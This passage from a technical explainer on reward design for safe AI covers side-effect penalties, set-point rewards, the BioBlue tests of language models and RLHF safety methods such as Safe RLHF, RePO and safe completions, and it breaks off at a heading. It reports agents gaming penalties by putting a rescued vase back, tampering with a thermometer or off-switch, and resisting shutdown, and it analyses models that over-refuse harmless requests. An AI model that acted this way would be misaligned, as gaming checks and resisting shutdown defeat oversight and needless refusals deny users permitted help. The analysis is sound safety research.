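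Their vase test gave the opposite result. The agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt that would otherwise have carried it to destruction. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the vase breaks, so rescuing it creates a lasting difference from the baseline. Agents penalised for all differences collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Relative reachability avoided this when it counted only decreases and ignored how long a state takes to reach, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so brought no penalty for the agent to undo. When the baseline was instead what would have happened without the latest action, every version behaved well. A two-way penalty therefore depends more on a good baseline than a one-way penalty does.

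The test environments are small, and Krakovna and colleagues chose each penalty's weight by its score on the hidden measure, so the results show how each design performs with its best weight. They also warn that penalising every difference can discourage desirable changes more than penalising only decreases does. For example, AUP would penalise a cleaning robot for unlocking a cupboard, because doing so gives it more options. If the designer worries about gains only because the agent might tamper with the off-switch, a separate alignment objective for tampering seems better than penalising all gains. The broad penalty is more useful against gains that nobody thought to list.

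### Set-points and target ranges

AUP compares the agent with what would happen otherwise. Often the designer knows the right value and can penalise distance from that. A *set-point* is such a target, and the usual reward for a measure *x* with set-point *x*\* is

$$R(x) = -(x - x^*)^2$$

This has a maximum of zero at the target and falls without limit on either side. Biologists call the regulation of an internal condition around a target *homeostasis*, so rewards of this kind are often called homeostatic. SEBA's squaring treated a repaired bottle like a dropped one because it discarded the sign. Here, discarding the sign is intended, because exceeding the target should count the same as falling short of it.

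Most real targets are ranges. Suppose the delivery robot's chilled box may be anywhere from 3 to 5 degrees, and the penalty is the squared distance outside that range:

| Temperature | Squared distance from 4 | Squared distance outside 3–5 | Warming above 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −16 | −9 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
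| 8 | −16 | −9 | −9 |

The penalty in the last column gives the robot no reason to keep the food from freezing. The one in the second column gives it a reason to correct every small fluctuation, even if each correction uses power or delays a parcel. With a range, the robot can leave the box alone until the temperature gets close to a limit. Like any squared penalty, the range penalty is small just past the limit.

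### Do bounded goals make an agent safer?

Roland Pihlakas, one of SEBA's designers, thinks they do. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas argues that most biological needs have an optimal zone, and that exceeding it harms that need as well as the others. A goal with such a zone has lower stakes than an unbounded one. Once the box is in range, the robot can gain nothing more from it, so it turns to whichever objective is furthest from its target, or rests if all are on target. An agent asked for 100 paperclips would make about 100 and stop. For open-ended goals, such as money, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns instead.

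The arithmetic supports this while every measure is near its target. The robot can gain at most 4 points by fixing a box that is 2 degrees out of range, whereas the reward for parcels has no upper limit. But the penalty has no limit either, and it grows with the square of the deviation. At 10 degrees out of range, fixing the box is worth 100 points, and the robot would neglect smaller problems to deal with it. Squaring is meant to set priorities in this way, but if the box's cooling has failed permanently, the robot may keep working on it while everything else drifts from its target. Capping the penalty would limit the damage, but all deviations beyond the cap would then receive the same penalty, however severe they were.

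The same property lets other people manipulate the robot. Someone can draw it away from its deliveries by heating the box to 14 degrees, which creates a penalty of 81. The robot could also bring the reading back into range by tampering with the thermometer.

A wrong target causes a different problem. If an engineer installs a thermometer that reports Fahrenheit and leaves the target at 4, the robot will hold the box at about −16 degrees Celsius. It will also resist anyone who tries to warm the food, because warming it moves the reading away from the target.

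An agent with a bounded goal may still keep adding precautions. Suppose a robot must keep 100 boxes in a storeroom, and there is a 1% chance that a thief takes ten. The expected squared penalty is 0.01 × 10² = 1. A lock that cuts the chance to 0.1% is worth 0.9 points, and a guard who cuts it to 0.01% is worth another 0.09. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so a robot with only this goal would keep adding precautions as long as they carried no penalty. Pihlakas relies on other objectives to limit this. Effort spent on the storeroom pulls them away from their targets, and at some point the robot does better to attend to them. This works only if each precaution has a downside that the robot's reward takes into account. Starting a second program that guards the storeroom and has no other goals might have almost none.

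Set-point rewards also affect how an agent treats shutdown. Every reward is zero or negative, so an agent that expects to lose half a point per step for another 100 steps would avoid losing 50 points by ending the episode at once. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent should accept shutdown without having a reason to shut itself down. A constant bonus per step would remove the incentive to quit, but a bonus larger than the usual penalty gives the agent a reason to keep going, and so to resist being switched off.

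### Aspirations instead of maximums

An agent with a set-point still maximises its closeness to the target. *Aspiration-based agents* are designed to avoid maximising. The designer states an acceptable expected total, and any policy that achieves it is good enough.

Suppose the aspiration is eight parcels per shift. The careful, brisk and reckless policies from the first example deliver 6, 9 and 14 parcels and break 0, 2 and 4 things. With a squared penalty on each shift's distance from eight, the agent always drives briskly and breaks two things per shift. An aspiration-based agent could drive briskly on two shifts in three and carefully on the third, which averages eight parcels and 1.3 breakages. It could also drive recklessly on one shift in four and carefully on the others, which averages eight parcels and one breakage.

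The designer can use this freedom to add further criteria, such as avoiding unusual or irreversible actions, that don't have to compete with an ever-rising task score. But an aspiration for the average, like any limit on an average, still allows individual shifts to be reckless. In this example, the policy with the fewest breakages has occasional reckless shifts.

### BioBlue

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested how language models handle bounded goals. They gave GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku four text-only simulations, each run ten times for 100 steps. At every step, the model received the current levels and its latest rewards, and replied with the amounts to consume or harvest. The rewards already suited these goals, either falling on both sides of a target or growing more slowly as a total rose.

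In the first task, the model keeps one internal level near a target while random fluctuations move it up and down. The second has two such levels, which are independent of each other. The third is to harvest potatoes that regrow more slowly when fewer remain. In the fourth, the model divides up to ten units per step between two resources with diminishing returns. The project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, gives these verdicts:

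| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Two targets | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Regrowing potatoes | Failed partially | Failed partially |
| Two resources, diminishing returns | Failed | Failed without a hint to balance, mostly succeeded with one |

These verdicts have no published failure rates. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the failures, because each run goes wrong at a different step and some runs favour one objective while others favour the second. That is a good reason to publish individual runs, but not to omit how many of the ten failed. Without that number, readers can't tell how common the problem is.

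In one run, GPT-4o mini still had both levels within ten units of their targets at step 40. It then began consuming the second resource at every step, whether or not it was needed, and that resource's level ended more than 200 units above its target. In another run, the model's consumption rose from 15 units per step to 20, then 25, and with a few interruptions had reached 325 by step 99, when the level was 10,984 above a target of 100. Only random fluctuations could bring a level down, so the model couldn't undo the excess, but it could have stopped adding to it. Pihlakas and colleagues report that models usually didn't recover once they had started to fail.

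In the fourth task, Claude 3.5 Haiku without the hint first divided its harvest fairly evenly. From step 11 it put all ten units into the first resource in almost every published step, and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. If the rewards were logarithmic, another unit of the second resource would by then have been worth seven times as much as another unit of the first.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider several explanations. One is that the models fall back on maximising a single quantity, perhaps because their training added objectives linearly. Another, which *BioBlue* favours in its latest abstract, is that the models copy the pattern of their own recent actions. The published runs fit the copying explanation better. Consumption of 15, 20, 25 and 30 looks like a continued number series. In the run that ended about 200 units too high, the model consumed 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 units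 of the second resource in steps 91 to 98, and a maximiser would have no reason to count down. Copying doesn't explain why the models coped well with a single target, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave as an open question.

BioBlue tests existing models by giving them the rewards as text in the prompt. It doesn't train any model on those rewards, so the results can't show whether training with set-point rewards would produce a more moderate model, although Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that it would. Both tested models are small, date from 2024, and are far behind the current best.

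### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

*From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) comes closer to that question with eight gridworld benchmarks covering homeostasis, diminishing returns, sustainable harvesting and sharing resources between agents. They test for failures including maximising a bounded objective, pursuing one objective at the expense of others, and ignoring safety constraints. Pihlakas ran standard reinforcement learning algorithms as baselines alongside language models. Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe the comparison as ongoing and say only that it may reveal weaknesses that both kinds of agent partly share.

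BioBlue dropped the grid partly because of cost. The project's developers estimated that one pass through the gridworld suite, with 20 episodes of 400 steps per benchmark, would cost a few hundred euros even with the cheapest commercial language model. A grid also fills a model's context window quickly, which would make it hard to tell whether the model had stopped balancing its objectives or had lost track of earlier steps.

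Yoshida (2025) trained a neural network with memory to keep an artificial agent's energy near a set-point in a world where food can change position at random. Yoshida froze the network at regular intervals during training and measured how long the agent survived. Survival time is a natural score for an agent that has to feed itself, but it tests moderation only weakly unless overeating shortens the agent's life as much as hunger does.

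## Combining helpfulness and safety in language model training

Developers who want a language model to be helpful and safe often score each answer twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. If they limit only the average harm, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones. If they penalise harm very heavily, the model may start refusing harmless requests. Two designs from 2025 are meant to prevent this by also giving bare refusals a low reward.

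### Helpfulness, harm and drift

A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). In the terms of reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, each token is an action, and the reward arrives when the answer is complete. Nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula:

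$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₀ are the answers, and *R* is the score. Equal scores mean that either answer is equally likely to be preferred, and a difference of 2 means that about 88% of people would prefer the higher-scoring answer. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

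Training a language model on such a score is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, because the model should keep what it learned earlier and because the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar text. With a harm score *C* and a penalty weight λ, the whole objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

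The last term measures how much more likely the new model π makes its own answers than the original model π<sub>ref</sub> did, on a logarithmic scale, and β sets its weight. The best policy for an objective of this form has a simple formula, which Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) use in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

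Because of the drift penalty, every finite harm weight leaves some chance of an unsafe answer, whereas a large enough linear penalty stopped the delivery robot from speeding altogether. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a safe answer and an unsafe one, the unsafe answer scores 3 points higher for helpfulness and 1 point higher for harm, and β is 1. With a harm weight of 5, the trained model still gives the unsafe answer about 12% of the time. With a weight of 10, it does so about once in 1,100 answers. But if the original model was a thousand times as likely to give the unsafe answer as the safe one, a weight of 10 only reduces the chance of an unsafe answer to 48%.

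### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained separate models for helpfulness and harm. Annotators ranked pairs of answers on each criterion independently and also labelled every answer as unsafe or safe, meaning it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall ranking.

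The labels give the harm score a meaningful zero, which rankings alone can't provide. Dai and colleagues trained the harm model, which they call a cost model, to give harmful answers positive scores and harmless answers negative ones. They wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, they limited the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

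A larger *d* makes the limit stricter. They enforced it with a multiplier.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. The share of answers to their test prompts that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also added new annotations, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had designed to provoke harmful answers.

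Of the seven fixed weights compared with the multiplier, 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, while 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than the multiplier did.

### Safety compensation

In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), Peng, Guo and colleagues point out a flaw, which they call *safety compensation*, in limiting the average cost of a model's answers. If a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

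Any limit on an average allows some compensation, as with the delivery robot's careful and reckless shifts. Harm scores allow more of it because they can be far below zero, whereas a shift can't have fewer than zero breakages. A single answer with a cost of −100 offsets twenty answers with a cost of 5. During training, the multiplier falls while the average is below the limit, which reduces the penalty for unsafe answers. A multiplier of 0.1 would turn a cost of 5 into a penalty of 0.5, which a modest gain in helpfulness outweighs.

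The proposed remedy, called RePO, rectifies each answer's cost before averaging, as Moghimi and Ávila Pires did with each episode's excess cost:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\, 0)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The two answers now count as 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so the model no longer meets the limit.

In each round of training, RePO sorts a batch of answers into safe and unsafe. It trains the model on the safe answers for helpfulness alone. For the unsafe ones, it subtracts λ times the harm signal from the helpfulness signal and divides the result by 1 + λ. When λ is 15, helpfulness has a sixteenth of the influence and harm has the rest. Since λ can only rise under a rectified cost, Peng and colleagues cap it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B, so in practice the method applies a large finite penalty rather than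 a strict constraint.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains on human comparisons directly, without a reinforcement learning step. The helpfulness column gives the change from the starting model. The next two columns come from the reward and cost models of Dai and colleagues, and the last comes from GPT-4o:

| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness | Average cost | Safe answers | Safe answers, GPT-4o |
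|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

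The Safe RLHF rows show that, on real prompts, safe answers can offset unsafe ones in the average cost. On Llama3.2-3B, the average cost is almost 7 points below the limit, yet nearly a quarter of the answers are unsafe. Training logs for Alpaca-7B show the same pattern. Near the end of training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO.

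RePO was trained with the same reward and cost models that produced the scores in the middle columns, so those scores probably overstate its performance. GPT-4o, a more independent judge, scored mostly different and more hostile prompts. It found many more unsafe answers from every method but still rated RePO well ahead. Some of the lead on Llama3.2-3B may come from tuning, since RePO's learning rate was two and a half times that of Safe RLHF. The GPT-4o prompts mostly concern hate speech, physical danger, controversy and malicious requests, so they don't test whether the model also refuses ordinary requests.

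### Rectifying the batch average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a rectified penalty, but they average first and rectify afterwards:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \lambda \max\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - d,\; 0\big)$$

The weight λ is fixed, which removes the multiplier and its oscillations. If rewards never exceed *R*<sub>max</sub> in size, they prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε when

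$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}$$

A policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε incurs a penalty of more than *R*<sub>max</sub>, so its total is below zero, and any policy that stays within the limit and has a non-negative reward scores higher. If rewards can be negative, the weight has to be twice as large. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.1, so the stated bound gives a weight of 10. If the only policy within the limit has a reward of −1, a policy that has a reward of 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.15 scores higher, with a total of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. With a weight of 20, its total is 1 − 3 = −2, so it scores lower.

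The bound guarantees little about the models that Pandit and colleagues trained. Their harm score is a probability between 0 and 1, and they used a weight of 20. If rewards can reach 10, this weight guarantees only that the average harm score exceeds the limit by no more than 0.5. They list the limit as −0.4 or −0.5, which no probability can meet, but they probably followed the sign convention of Safe RLHF, which would make the real limit 0.4 or 0.5. With a limit of 0.5, the bound would allow an average harm probability of 1.

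Answers can still compensate for each other under this design. The pair with costs of −10 and +5 averages −2.5, which is rectified to zero, so neither answer is penalized. Harm scores between 0 and 1 reduce the problem, because a safe answer can offset only a limited amount of harm. But with a limit of 0.5, a batch in which half the answers are certainly harmful and half are certainly harmless would still pass. Small batches help, since a batch of one involves no averaging. Pandit and colleagues used four prompts per processor.

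Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety only on average, and argue that constraining every answer would make training brittle by focusing it on the worst violation. That is a fair objection to a worst-case rule, but RePO averages the rectified costs instead of using only the largest. Pandit and colleagues also use the per-answer form when the model is in use. They draw ten candidate answers, subtract about 20 times any excess harm from each one's helpfulness, and keep the best. On 80 prompts, this gave 76 safe answers, compared with 49 when they applied the same selection to a Safe RLHF model.

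Pandit and colleagues also changed the harm score. A model trained on rankings has to score one of two harmless answers as more harmful than the other. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five labels, and Pandit and colleagues show that the comparisons can push a safe answer's harm score above zero. They replaced this model with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe.

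To separate the two changes, they trained a model with each combination and asked human reviewers to judge its answers to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a set of requests for testing whether a model gives harmful answers:

| Harm score | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed, rectified average | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
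| New classifier | Fixed, rectified average | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The new harm score alone added 14 percentage points of safety and the new penalty alone added 10.5, so the quality of the harm score mattered at least as much as the form of the penalty. The experiment also can't separate the effect of rectification from the effect of the penalty's weight, because whenever the average is above the limit, the method is a linear penalty with a weight of 20, which may be larger than the multiplier was.

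Other researchers have replaced the constraint on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists HC-RLHF, which requires a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of its mean. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while it generates text.

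### Log-sigmoid rewards

Wang and colleagues asked a different question: what should a developer do to each score before adding them? They suppose that people want answers that are good on every criterion, and they call an answer good if a person would prefer it to a reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this is σ(*R<sub>i</sub>* − *R<sub>i</sub>*<sup>ref</sup>) for criterion *i*. If the judgements on different criteria are independent, the probability that an answer is good on all of them is the product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

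$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \ln \sigma\big(R_i(x,y) - R_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Each term rises by almost one point for every point of the original score when that score is far below the reference, but is nearly flat when the score is far above it. Raising a weak score therefore helps much more than raising a strong one. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another does so 99.9% of the time, training on the raw score with β = 1 multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten. Training on the transformed score multiplies it by only 1.01.

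The transformation also changes how criteria combine. One answer might beat both the helpfulness and harmlessness references 90% of the time, while another beats them 45% and 99% of the time, respectively. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum favours neither. The transformed scores favour the balanced answer by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8.

This is another soft maximin, but it avoids some of the scaling trouble of ELA and SFELLA. Losses grow linearly instead of exponentially, so a very bad score can't overwhelm the calculation. The inputs also share a unit, because a Bradley–Terry score is a logarithm of odds. But the developer has to choose the references. When training for harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as references, so an answer that is already clearly safer than a refusal gains little from becoming safer.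 For helpfulness alone, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's answers to each prompt.

They tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Compared with the best weighted sum at the same amount of drift from the starting model, the transformed rewards produced more answers that beat that model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They also made the model less likely to write answers as lists or tell people to consult a professional, both of which the reward models had encouraged. In a separate test on helpfulness, the reference and the log-sigmoid helped only when used together. The reference alone made no difference, and the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made the results worse.

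Since the method treats all criteria alike, it can also favour harmful answers. A useless refusal might beat the references 1% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness, for a product of 0.0099. A harmful but useful answer might score 90% and 10%, for a product of 0.09, about nine times the refusal's. A developer can prevent this by lowering the helpfulness reference, so that a refusal scores higher against it, or by making sure the model has a better safe answer available.

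### Over-refusal

A model *over-refuses* when it turns down requests it could safely answer. Refusing is an easy way to avoid harm, so any safety term that outweighs helpfulness tends to encourage it. When Pandit and colleagues raised their penalty weight from 20 to 30, every answer was safe by their harm score, but many became much less helpful. With weights between 3 and 10, adjusted during training, about half of the answers to hostile prompts remained unsafe.

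The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of classifiers for harmful text and an experiment that used one to train a model for safety alone. The Qwen team gave Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, a reward of 1 if the classifier rated both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore earned as much as the best safe answer. The trained model was almost perfectly safe, but only because it refused extremely often.

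Over-refusal can also come from a harm score that reacts to alarming words. XSTest, a benchmark for this problem, has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 that are dangerous. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model was right on only 18 of the harmless prompts when scoring a Safe RLHF model's answers, while their own classifier was right on 225. In another test, the cost model labeled 422 of 466 safe answers unsafe. Dai and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 85% to 96% for their cost models, which is hard to reconcile with these results, so the two groups may have applied the models differently.

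The trained models differed much less than the harm scores did. Human reviewers judged that the Safe RLHF model wrongly refused 29 of the 250 harmless prompts and the Certifiable Safe RLHF model wrongly refused 25. Safer answers to hostile prompts therefore didn't lead to more refusals of harmless ones, but refusing one harmless request in ten will still frustrate users.

RePO reduces one incentive to over-refuse, because it trains safe answers for helpfulness alone. An ordinary linear penalty keeps shrinking as a safe answer becomes more cautious, which raises the total reward, while RePO gives no reward for the extra caution. But a bare refusal still scores much higher than an unsafe answer under RePO, and a model that rarely produces useful safe answers has little besides refusals to learn from.

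### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI changed what counts as a good answer to a risky request. Its earlier models learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests for the same information about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one that read like a technical exercise and flatly refused the other.

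With *safe completions*, the reward depends on the answer instead of the apparent intent of the request. One model scores its helpfulness *h* and another its safety *s*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Severe violations have a safety score of 0, and minor ones fall in between. An answer can be directly helpful by doing what the user asked, or indirectly helpful, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. A refusal can therefore earn a good reward if it is useful.

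The product is also a kind of penalty. If *v* = 1 − *s* is the size of the violation, then *hs* = *h* − *hv*, so the reward is helpfulness minus a linear penalty whose weight is the helpfulness itself. That weight is never more than 1. The next table compares several rewards for four possible answers to a risky request:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Safety alone | *h* − *v* | *h* − 3*v* | *h* × *s* |
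|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with dangerous detail | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −2.1 | 0 |
| Full, with a slight violation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| Safe overview | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The overview and the refusal have the same safety score. Multiplying helpfulness by safety ranks the overview far above the refusal, but it ranks the slight violation higher still, so it doesn't strictly enforce the safety policy. A weighted sum with a weight of 3 ranks the overview first. The product also can't fall below zero, which limits the penalty for risky answers. If the full answer had a 30% chance of a safety score of 0 and otherwise scored 1, its expected reward would be 0.63, slightly more than the overview's. An advantage of multiplication is that one answer's safety can't offset another's harm, because each answer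 is scored separately and no limit applies to the average.

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe completions in two models with otherwise identical design and training. Human reviewers rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. They considered 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained one in 30%, with the rest tied. The share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower for the safe-completion model. In automated grading, that model was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, although its failures tended to be less severe.

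GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, showed a similar pattern relative to o3, but the two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results support the whole approach more than the multiplication itself. The safe-completion model also learned from different example answers, which showed it how to give a partial answer or a helpful refusal. Yuan and colleagues did not report a version trained on the same examples with a weighted sum, so it is unknown how much the multiplication contributed.

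### Penalising refusals

The Qwen team's second reward penalises refusals explicitly. With *H* as the score from a helpfulness model, it is

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, H) & \text{if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, H) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ H & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An unsafe answer scores at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, however helpful they seem. As long as ordinary answers score above −5, a safe answer scores highest, then a refusal, then an unsafe answer. This resembles a thresholded ordering, except that helpfulness still affects the score within each level if it is low enough.

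The gap between the penalties for refusals (−5) and unsafe answers (−10) affects how much risk the model should take. Suppose an answer scores 2 for helpfulness if the classifier considers it safe, and has a probability *p* of being unsafe. Ignoring the training algorithm's normalisation of rewards within each group of answers, its expected reward is 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 2 − 12*p*. This is higher than −5 whenever *p* is below 7/12, so the model should answer unless the risk is above about 58%. If a refusal scored 0 instead, the threshold would be about 17%. A designer who penalises refusals therefore has to increase the penalty for harm as well, or the model will answer in doubtful cases where it should refuse.

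In the Qwen team's experiment, this did not prevent a large gain in safety. The share of safe answers rose from about 60% to more than 97%, without the extreme refusals that the safety-only reward had produced. The training prompts were all harmful requests, some of them disguised, and the reward penalised refusing even these. One likely reason safety still improved is that the model could usually score well without refusing or complying, by giving a safe answer that offered something useful. OpenAI's score for indirect helpfulness also encourages such answers.

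## How reward normalisation changes a penalty's effect

The training algorithm rescales the penalties of −5 and −10 in the Qwen team's reward before the model learns from them. Many language models are trained with a method that compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, then divides the difference by the spread of those rewards. This rescaling can give a penalty of 100 the same effect as a penalty of 1. It can also make a tiny extra reward the main influence on what the model learns.

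### Group-relative training

A training algorithm has to judge whether an answer was better or worse than the model usually manages on that prompt. Older methods train a second network to predict the usual reward. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead has the model write several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. The score of answer *i*, called its *advantage*, is

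$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is its reward and *G* is the number of answers in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, and a larger advantage means a stronger push.

Suppose four answers are equally good, except that one breaks a rule and receives a penalty *p*. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −*p*, with a mean of −*p*/4 and a standard deviation of √3*p*/4. The advantage of the bad answer is

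$$\frac{-p + p/4}{\sqrt{3}\,p/4} = -\sqrt{3} \approx -1.73$$

Normalisation cancels the penalty *p*, so squaring it changes nothing. The advantage depends only on how many answers in the group break the rule. A single violation in a group of 16 gets an advantage of −3.87. If all 16 answers break the rule equally, every advantage is zero and the penalty has no effect. Some implementations divide by *G* − 1 when they calculate the standard deviation, which gives −1.5 for a single violation in a group of four, but *p* still cancels.

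Squaring the penalty changes the advantages when violations in the same group differ in size. For four answers with violations of 0, 0, 1 and 3, a linear penalty gives advantages of 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63, and a squared penalty gives 0.66, 0.66, 0.40 and −1.72. The worst answer's advantage barely changes, but squaring gives the answer with the small violation a positive advantage, so training makes that answer more likely.

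### How a harsh penalty weakens the task signal

Now let success vary too. Suppose the four answers cover every combination of success (1 or 0) and violation (0 or −*p*), so the rewards are 1, 0, 1 − *p* and −*p*. Their standard deviation is √(1 + *p*²)/2. The gap in advantage between the successful and unsuccessful clean answers is therefore

$$\frac{1-0}{\sqrt{1+p^2}/2} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{1+p^2}}$$

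and the gap between a clean answer and a violating one with the same success is *p* times as large.

| Penalty | Gap for success | Gap for avoiding a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.99 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.00 |

With normalised rewards, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 strengthens the push against violations by only 41% and weakens the push towards success by 86%. Squaring a violation of 3 raises the penalty from 3 to 9, which strengthens the push against violations by 5% and weakens the push towards success by about two thirds.

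Within this group, the penalty still counts *p* times as much as success, as the designer intended. Combining groups causes the distortion. In a group with two successes, two failures and no violations, the gap for success is 2, so with a penalty of 10 the model learns the task ten times as strongly from that prompt as from the one with violations. The penalty for drifting from the original model doesn't shrink with the task signal, so it counts for more relative to that signal.

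This interferes with multipliers, which work by changing a penalty's weight until a limit holds. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that GRPO in effect replaces each weight λ with

$$\tilde\lambda = \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

where σ<sub>*C*</sub> is the standard deviation of that cost within the group and σ<sub>total</sub> is the standard deviation of the combined reward. Changing one multiplier changes σ<sub>total</sub>, and with it the effective weight of everything else. They trained an agent to cross a gridworld with a limit of 1% on stepping in lava and another on running its battery low. Under ordinary GRPO, both violation rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, although the learned multipliers were small. When they normalised the reward and each cost separately before applying the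 multipliers, the agent used the violations it was allowed and training was more stable.

They also trained a vision-language model to plan driving routes, with a target of 99% for avoiding collisions and for staying on the road and in the right direction. Separate normalisation raised the overall driving score from 0.743 to 0.774 on real scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 on synthetic ones. Ordinary GRPO, using a product reward that drops to zero after any serious violation, scored 0.612 on the real scenes, below the model's 0.651 before reinforcement learning. Such a reward gives no task signal when every answer in a group contains a serious violation.

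### GDPO

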